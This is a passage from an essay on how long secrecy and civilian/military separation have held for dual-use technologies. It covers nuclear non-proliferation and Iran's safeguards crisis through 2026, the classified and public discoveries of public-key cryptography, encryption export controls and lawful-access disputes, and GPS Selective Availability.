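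In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) traces the deadlock to three disputes: the form of control, the order of the stages, and sanctions and the veto. She criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet government needed. The negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended their talks in November 1949, two months after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

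Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers had conflicting interests around the world. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and Stalin and his successors strongly resisted letting Western inspectors in.

The talks collapsed for reasons that had little to do with whether the technical line was sound. Nobody tried the line as proposed, so the collapse is no evidence that it would have failed. The collapse does support von Neumann's point that worldwide enforcement has to wait until states have settled their conflicts.

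### Inspection instead of ownership

By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was more abundant than the 1946 advisers believed, and international ownership of every mine no longer looked practical. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace instead. Under this plan, as Summerscales describes it, the United States would share selected nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to develop weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, mainly checks what governments do with the dangerous plants that the Atomic Development Authority would have owned.

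The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made this bargain general. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. In return, the treaty confirms a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

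That right covers most of the activities that the 1946 advisers had classed as dangerous. A member without nuclear weapons may mine uranium, enrich it, make plutonium and extract it, provided that the material stays in peaceful use and inspectors can verify this. The dividing line now depended on the purpose of an activity rather than its type, and enforcing it relied on inspection of national plants, the method that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected.

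Nuclear safeguards work like a financial audit. The government reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and provides the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to measure samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If the measurements don't match the accounts, some material may have been removed. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking material. The formal aim is to detect a diversion in time for others to respond, and to deter governments through the risk of early detection. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one to three months for material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or years of reprocessing, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

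An audit of declared material can miss plants that a government keeps secret. Before 1991, routine inspections of Iraq's declared material missed its secret nuclear work. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A separate rule change requires governments to report new plants earlier. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that a government originally had to send a plant's design no later than about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the modified rule, it must send the first information as soon as it decides to build.

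### India's "peaceful" explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Its government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any promise.

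India's claim that its 1974 test was a peaceful explosion was less absurd then than it sounds now. Both superpowers had programmes to use nuclear explosions for digging canals or releasing natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on the benefits of peaceful explosions. India had not joined the treaty, and the agreement on the CIRUS reactor predated the IAEA and did not provide for its inspections. But a nuclear device that can move earth can also destroy a city, so a promise of peaceful use is no protection when the owner alone decides how to use the device.

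India's test is evidence against the particular line that Atoms for Peace had drawn between civilian and military nuclear technology. It is weaker evidence that the two cannot be separated at all, although it is sometimes taken as proof of that. The CIRUS reactor made plutonium in useful quantities, and India had built a plant to extract it. The 1946 advisers had listed both activities as dangerous and would have kept both out of national control. They were right about the danger in this case, but the exporters did not apply their standard.

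CIRUS had started up in 1960, so the promise lasted fourteen years until the explosion. That is longer than von Neumann's decade, but India used the time to acquire skills and material, and foreign governments had very little warning of the test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 the main exporting countries, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting to agree on common rules. They became particularly cautious about selling enrichment plants and plants for extracting plutonium, so export controls restored part of the 1946 line.

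### Centrifuges and the Khan network

In 1946 enriching uranium required a huge plant like Oak Ridge, which used a great deal of electricity. Later plants used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 concentrates towards the outside. A centrifuge plant needs only a small fraction of the electricity of the older plants and can fit inside an ordinary-looking building or a tunnel. Oppenheimer's group had counted on the steps to a bomb being difficult and conspicuous. Centrifuges made one of the largest steps easier to hide, which illustrates why the line would not stay fixed.

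Most of the effort of enriching uranium for weapons goes into reaching the level used in reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A perfect plant, which removed only the other atoms, would have to remove about 825 of them to reach 4 per cent uranium-235, a typical level for power-reactor fuel. It would have to remove 988 to reach 60 per cent and 992 to reach the 90 per cent usual in weapons. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and the effort is not proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the pattern is the same. Reactor fuel is therefore much closer to weapons material than the percentages suggest, and uranium at 60 per cent needs little further enrichment.

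In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together and enrich uranium for civilian power stations, and they formed a company called Urenco. From 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for an engineering subcontractor on the project. He had access to centrifuge designs and helped translate some of them. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

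Five years had passed since the three governments signed their agreement, the half decade von Neumann had named. But having the designs again did not mean having a weapon. Pakistan still had to build a plant, buy thousands of components abroad and learn to run the machines. It probably became able to make a bomb in the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan came home, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

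Khan then used his foreign suppliers to sell the technology. From the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. Libya had bought a bomb design and a great deal of equipment but never had a working enrichment plant, which fits the earlier evidence on tacit knowledge.

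International ownership might not have prevented the theft. The Atomic Development Authority would have employed engineers from many countries, and the 1946 advisers thought it unwise to exclude outside experts from the dangerous work, so someone like Khan could still have copied its drawings. But any national enrichment plant would have been illegal, whatever its purpose and wherever its designs came from. Under the existing rules, inspectors who find a centrifuge plant in a treaty member must still work out what it is for.

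Pakistan is also a case where other governments had warning and made little use of it. They knew about its enrichment programme by the end of the 1970s, and the United States cut off aid over it in 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States restored the aid because it needed Pakistan's help, and no inspection system could have corrected that decision.

### Does civilian nuclear power lead to the bomb?

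India and Pakistan are only two countries, chosen here because efforts to separate civilian from military use failed in them. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) looked at civilian nuclear aid more generally and found that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and ultimately to acquire them. This held even for aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research or power reactors. He advised major exporters to reconsider such assistance. His companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used a data set of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000.

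This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Civilian aid may give a government the people and equipment for a bomb, and so tempt it to build one. Or a government that already wants a bomb may ask for civilian aid as cover. Fuhrmann favours the first explanation. Statistical controls for factors such as military threats can help distinguish the two, but nobody can directly observe what a government secretly wanted when it signed an aid agreement.

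Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also has political effects that work against proliferation. It attracts foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and it makes sanctions more damaging, because the country could lose imported fuel and the electricity it generates. South Korea and Taiwan fit this argument well. Both had research that could have led to weapons alongside ambitious power programmes, and both gave up that research under pressure from the United States, on which they depended.

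The numbers support Miller on power stations. About thirty countries generate nuclear electricity, and roughly two dozen of them have no nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only India and Pakistan had a civilian nuclear power station before they had a bomb or the means to make one, while the other seven took a more direct route. (France's early reactors at Marcoule produced some electricity, but their main purpose was to make plutonium.)

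Fuhrmann could still be right about aid, because he and Miller studied different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, whereas Miller studied programmes to generate power. India's bomb came from a research reactor, so it is stronger evidence about aid than about electricity. Proliferation can also be rare even if aid makes it more likely. If aid doubled a risk of one per cent, the great majority of recipients would still never build a bomb.

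Most countries with power reactors have no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and buy their fuel instead. Exporters have encouraged this by selling reactors much more readily than enrichment or extraction plants, and a country with only a few reactors would save little by enriching its own uranium. The result is close to the division proposed in 1946, without the international authority. Where this division exists, it has kept nuclear power in wide use for half a century while restraining some governments that had shown an interest in weapons. By the standard set out earlier, this is a strong counterexample to von Neumann's "never".

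### Iran and the end of inspections

Iran is the hardest case because it is a treaty member that insisted on enriching its own uranium. Its safeguards agreement came into force on 15 May 1974. It began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in the late 1980s without telling the IAEA, and an opposition group exposed its plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran later enriched uranium far above that limit. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA says that Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

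Iran began restricting inspectors' access well before its plants were bombed in June 2025. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early design information. The IAEA also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, and can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has. But inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes the inspections before June 2025 as nearly daily.

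On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations over undeclared material and activities. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning (Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant*, 2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

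Its estimate of Iran's enriched uranium at that moment is the last one based on reliable information:

| Enrichment, uranium-235 | Uranium in gas form (uranium hexafluoride) |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |

By an IAEA standard, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. This stock likely survived the June 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iranian officials have said that damage to the plants at Natanz and Fordow stopped enrichment.

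In September 2025 Iran agreed to resume inspections, but it terminated the agreement ten weeks later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station, but none of the enrichment plants. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any action there (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), so the veto that Baruch tried to remove in 1946 still limits enforcement.

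In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted some. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

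Safeguards failed to prevent Iran from getting close to a bomb, but they worked much better as a warning to other governments. Between 2003 and 2025, foreign governments had regular measurements of Iran's declared uranium. During that time they negotiated, imposed sanctions and threatened force, and the 2015 agreement temporarily reduced the stockpile. Intelligence agencies and the opposition group deserve some of the credit for the warning, since inspectors had not discovered Natanz by themselves.

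The separation between nuclear power and nuclear weapons has therefore lasted far longer than a decade in countries that only run reactors. In countries that also enrich uranium or extract plutonium, it has mostly been a delay, whose length depends on what outsiders can see. Since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to say how much time is left there. The twelve scientists of 1946 advised against counting on even a year without reasonable assurance that no separation plant existed, and Iran has declared one that inspectors have never seen.

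## Cryptography: classified discoveries and their public rediscovery

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a cleaner test of secrecy than the atomic bomb, because Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design and every country also needed scarce material to build one. In the 1970s, cryptographers at a British intelligence agency and an American company made several discoveries in secret, and university researchers later made the same ones independently. Nobody needed a factory to use them, so the time between the secret discovery and the public one is a fairly direct measure of how long the secret lasted.

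### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the information that locks and unlocks a message. Armed forces therefore had to produce, deliver and guard huge quantities of key. In the 1960s James Ellis worked for CESG, the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, that protected official communications. As Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, it seemed obvious to everyone that a recipient had to know something in advance that an eavesdropper did not.

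Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a telephone call should add noise to the line while the other person spoke. The recipient knew what noise he had added and could subtract it, but an eavesdropper could not. The callers needed no shared secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he proved within minutes that they could. His proof relied on tables of numbers too large to use in practice. He called the idea "non-secret encryption", and it is now known as public-key cryptography.

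A colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method in 1973. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product is hard. The steps below follow Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), with primes small enough to check by hand.

1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 5, and keeps them secret. She sends out their product, 15, which anyone may see.
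2. The sender wants to send the number 7. He raises it to the power of 15, which gives 4,747,561,509,943, and divides by 15. The remainder is 13, and he sends that.
3. The recipient uses her primes to find two exponents. The first is 3, because 3 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 (one less than 5). The second is 1, because 5 × 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 (one less than 3).
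4. She raises 13 to the power of 3, which gives 2,197 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. She raises 13 to the power of 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 with both remainders is 7.

An eavesdropper sees 15 and 13, and can read the message only by working out that 15 is 3 × 5. Factoring 15 is easy, but the difficulty grows very quickly with the size of the number. Cocks estimated that with a 100-digit product, the sender and recipient would need at most about 12 million steps, and the eavesdropper about 10 million billion billion. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor large numbers, so users now typically choose products of more than 600 digits.

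Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The sender encrypts a message and the recipient encrypts it again, as if each had put a padlock on the same box. The sender then removes his layer, and the recipient removes hers. This works because the layers can come off in any order, but each message has to be transmitted three times.

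Williamson later found a simpler way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11, which is 5. The first then computes 5³ and the second 8⁴, and both get a remainder of 4 when they divide by 11. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5, but if the numbers were large, it would be extremely hard to work out the secret exponents from them.

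### How long GCHQ's secret lasted

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976 and a method for agreeing on a key that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described an encryption method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. The dates below come from Ellis's reference list.

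| Result | Secret paper | Open publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

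The last interval is too short, because Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. But he thought of it after his January 1974 paper, so the true interval is less than two years and ten months. Ellis's result had the longest lead, but it showed only that a method could exist. The secret lasted a little over three years, counting from the first working version.

These intervals support von Neumann's estimate of half a decade, which was if anything too long. Even these intervals may overstate how long the discoveries stayed secret, since another country's agency could have made them too and kept quiet. But the known cases are a biased sample. A secret enters the record only after someone has rediscovered, leaked or declassified it, so the secrets that have lasted longest may be missing.

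GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1 December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's first paper and more than twenty after Diffie and Hellman's. It released a history that Ellis had written in 1987. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that Ellis had died a few days earlier. The evidence that GCHQ made the discoveries first comes mainly from its own papers, though a document that the NSA, its American counterpart, later released fits the same chronology.

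Ellis wrote that document in December 1977, nearly eight years after his proof, and it also shows that his colleagues at GCHQ were only then starting to consider applications. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman's ideas as the foundation for most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet. GCHQ had kept the whole invention secret, including its civilian uses, so it had not separated the useful parts from the harmful ones.

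### A secret that lasted sixteen years

Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, so that a thief could not copy the message authorising a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

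DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the key with half of the 64 bits and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message far through the rounds, because the key affects what goes into every table.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how an attacker can work around the unknown key. The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in known places, and tracks only the difference between them. Combining a message with the key flips certain bits. Because the same bits flip in both messages, the messages still differ in the same places, so the attacker can follow the difference through this step without knowing the key.

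The tables change the difference, but unevenly. For one input difference in the first table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference. If the sixteen possible output differences were equally common, each would come from only two pairs. The attacker links likely steps like this into a pattern across the rounds, has the machine encrypt many pairs, and looks for one whose encrypted versions differ as predicted. Such a pair reveals information about the key.

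Coppersmith was on the IBM team, which knew the method by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. The designers allowed no output difference to come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so a pattern has at most a one in four chance of getting through each table. They also arranged the tables so that a pattern has to get through at least 1.6 of them per round on average, or about nineteen over the twelve rounds that an attacker needs to predict. If these steps are independent, the chance of a pattern holding is at most one in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion. The best attack that Biham and Shamir eventually found needed some 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's machine.

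After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its design criteria, because they would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers and so reduced the American lead over other countries. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, began working on the method in Israel that year. Sean Murphy published it in 1990, and shortly afterwards *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir 1990) applied it to DES. The secret lasted about sixteen years, or fourteen if den Boer's partial rediscovery ended it. It lasted longer if the NSA knew of the method before IBM did.

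Several factors may explain why this secret lasted so much longer than GCHQ's. Anyone building a computer network had a reason to want public-key cryptography, whereas a method of attack mainly interested people who broke ciphers, and few did so openly in the 1970s. Academics who wanted a cipher to break chose DES, which IBM had strengthened against this attack. The secret also concerned the details of a design, the kind of knowledge that the Defense Science Board thought easiest to protect. A single case cannot show how much each factor mattered, or how much was luck.

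IBM and the NSA had also achieved a separation, because everyone who used DES got the protection while the public did not learn how to attack weaker ciphers. Von Neumann expected secrecy to last about five years and a division between useful and harmful subjects to last at most ten, and this separation lasted longer than either. But the secrecy left NTT's designers with no warning about the weakness in their cipher, and it led many people to suspect that the unexplained tables in DES contained a secret trapdoor. They had some grounds for distrust. According to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL library, the NSA had tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made it easier to try every possible key, before they compromised on 56.

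### Why export controls on encryption failed

Until 1996 American law treated most encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The restrictions depended on both who would use the encryption and how strong it was. Americans could use encryption of any strength, while foreigners generally got a weaker version. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits.

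Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its international one. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The US export limit rose to 56 bits in stages. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

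By then strong encryption had long been available abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used RSA to protect email. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible export violation, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of pages and turned them back into a working program.

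The distinction between a book and a disk was also hard to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The full court then withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

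Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few countries, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. Free-speech law probably mattered less than commerce in this change, since the courts never settled the Bernstein case. Foreign competitors could build strong products from published research, online shopping needed secure connections, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. But the Constitution did make it very difficult to stop Americans from publishing. Customs officers also could not intercept a download as they can a crate of AI chips, whose export the United States now controls.

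The controls still had some effect. Anyone who cared could get PGP, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the controls probably kept many foreign communications easy to read for several years. The controls also left a weakness that harmed Americans. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

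### The Clipper chip

Export controls did not stop criminals inside the United States from using encryption. In April 1993 the White House proposed key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key needed to read someone's messages. Telephones would contain the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls using a secret algorithm from the NSA. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send a packet of data from which anyone with both halves could recover the key for that call. The agencies would release the halves only to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. The proposal was meant to give lawful users strong encryption without letting criminals use it to evade wiretaps.

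In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in this plan. The receiving chip checked the packet with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try fake packets until the chip accepted one, and then make an encrypted call that the police could not decrypt. The scheme was voluntary, and few people bought the telephones. According to Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* (2026), the government failed to persuade telecommunications companies to adopt the chip.

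The cryptographers' main objection did not depend on that flaw. In 1997 eleven specialists, including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Schneier, warned that any system for giving police access to keys would create new ways for others to get in. A store of keys attracts spies and tempts corrupt staff, and a thief with a key can decrypt messages as easily as a detective can. Such a system would also have to serve thousands of police forces, in countries that do not trust one another. Criminals could avoid it by using strong encryption programs already in circulation.

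Police and intelligence agencies reply that no other private space is beyond the reach of a court. A British government spokesperson, quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, compared online data to a home, a parcel or a car, which a judge can authorise the police to search. The European Commission stated in 2025 that 85 per cent of criminal investigations now depend on electronic evidence (Observador's *Comissão Europeia propõe roteiro para acesso de dados digitais de criminalidade*, 2025), but this figure does not measure how often encryption keeps that evidence from the police. Martin also reports that two GCHQ officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that investigators had access.

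GCHQ's officials may be right about many criminals, who use the same popular apps as everyone else. But the careful ones, who are often the most dangerous, would switch to other apps. The cryptographers' worry about stolen access also has a precedent. In 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into American telephone companies and reportedly reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether the extra convictions are worth that risk to everyone else, and neither has good figures.

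### Lawful access in 2025 and 2026

GCHQ has used its early discoveries to support its credentials in this dispute. In 2016 its director, Robert Hannigan, published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany a speech at MIT on encryption backdoors, as The Aperiodical reported. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can now issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to remain able to provide data on lawful request.

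One of these notices concerned Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot give the files to the police or lose them to hackers. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 after receiving the notice. *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted user data* (Henrys, 2026) reports that Britain later dropped its demand after months of talks with the Trump administration, then issued a new one that did not cover American users. Apple filed a complaint in July 2026.

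For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed, although newspapers had reported it and President Trump had discussed it in public. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that it existed, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027. British users still cannot use the feature, though Apple's messages and video calls remain end-to-end encrypted, so only the people communicating can read or hear them (TechRadar's *A victory for privacy*). The notice was supposed to help police reach suspects, but everyone in Britain has lost the feature's protection, while users in other countries keep it.

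The European Union has spent more than four years on a different approach, having companies scan messages for images of child sexual abuse and for adults trying to groom children. Mondaq's *Chat Control* traces the proposal's history. In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order scanning even on services with end-to-end encryption. The European Parliament excluded those services from its position in November 2023, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents the member governments, suggested dropping compulsory scanning. A temporary law allowing companies to scan voluntarily expired in April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the EU restored voluntary scanning in July, until 2028.

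A company running an encrypted service would have to scan messages on the user's device, before encrypting them or after decrypting them. Supporters can argue that this leaves the encryption intact. In an open letter of December 2026, 629 scientists and security specialists replied that it defeats the purpose of encryption and compared it to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes (Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?*). They also wrote that no one can yet detect grooming or previously unknown images with an error rate below a few per cent. Software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100 million innocent messages would report a million of them.

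Child-protection groups disagree. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, has dismissed the technical criticisms as misconceptions. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, the charity also thinks Parliament's plan to scan only individual suspects is a mistake, given the size of the problem. That objection is fair, since the plan would miss offenders the police don't know about. But the error rate matters most when companies scan everyone, because innocent messages vastly outnumber criminal ones.

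By late November 2026, the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community. They had not agreed whether companies may look for new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve each search. They were due to meet again on 8 December.

The Commission also plans to fund decryption tools for police towards the end of the decade (Clubic's *Bruxelles veut faire d'Europol une super police*, 2026). The Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that the EU's decryption plans concern phones that police have already seized, not chat messages in general (Security.NL's *Minister*). Breaking into seized phones is risky because it relies on security flaws that criminals could also find. But officers must have each phone in hand and unlock it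 separately, so they cannot use this method to search millions of people at once.

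## Satellite navigation: one signal for soldiers, a worse one for civilians

In the 1990s American export rules limited foreigners to weaker encryption than Americans could buy. Over the same years the US military gave civilians everywhere, Americans included, a less accurate version of the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver. The Air Force could not choose who picked up the signal, so it added errors to the civilian signal and gave its own forces a way to remove them. This policy, called Selective Availability, separated military from civilian use by accuracy, and the restriction was built into the satellites.

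### How GPS works and how the military degraded it

Each of the system's 24 satellites transmits its position and the time. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but the clock is cheap, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out the clock's error. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a satellite clock error of 100 nanoseconds puts the distance out by 30 metres.

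The satellites transmitted a short, simple code for everyone and a much longer one for the military. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected the civilian code to be accurate to 100 metres and the military one to 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a smaller gap. In the late 1970s a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres for national security. The Pentagon chose 500 metres, then relaxed the limit to 100 metres in 1983.

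Selective Availability enforced that limit from 25 March 1990. The Air Force added small, constantly changing errors to the satellites' clocks, and could also falsify the orbital positions they transmitted. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing note from 2000, explains that the errors followed a code that authorised receivers could use to remove them. The errors also varied in a way that stopped other users from quickly averaging them out.

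The accuracy figures below come from the National Research Council, except those on the Coast Guard's correction service, which come from the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center.

| Service | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian signal, degraded | 100 m |
| Civilian signal, not degraded | about 30 m expected, 5 to 10 m in tests |
| Military signal | 21 m |
| Civilian signal with Coast Guard corrections | 10 m promised, typically 1 to 3 m |

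The 100, 30 and 21 metre figures are conservative specifications that a receiver should meet 95 per cent of the time, and many receivers did better.

Less than six months after introducing the degradation, the Pentagon set it to zero for the Gulf War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, the military had too few of its own receivers, and many soldiers were using commercial ones that they had bought or their families had sent. Iraq could have used the better signal too, but the Pentagon evidently thought its own troops had more to gain from it. The degradation resumed on 1 July 1991, and the Pentagon suspended it again for the first operations in Haiti.

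### Subtracting the error

Civilians could remove most of the error without the military's code by using differential GPS, which needs a receiver at a precisely surveyed point.

1. The station knows where it is, so it can calculate its distance from a satellite. The answer is 21,000,000 metres.
2. The signal gives a distance of 21,000,060 metres, because the satellite's clock is off by 200 nanoseconds. The station broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres.
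3. A ship nearby measures its own distance from the same satellite as 21,030,063 metres. It subtracts 60 and gets 21,030,003.
4. The true distance is 21,030,000 metres, so the ship's error has fallen from 63 metres to 3. The ship repeats this for each satellite it is using.

The station's correction works regardless of how much of the 60 metres was deliberate. False orbital positions are slightly harder to correct because they change the measured distance by different amounts in different places, so a correction becomes less accurate as the ship moves away from the station. Wide-area networks solve this by sending separate corrections for each satellite's orbit.

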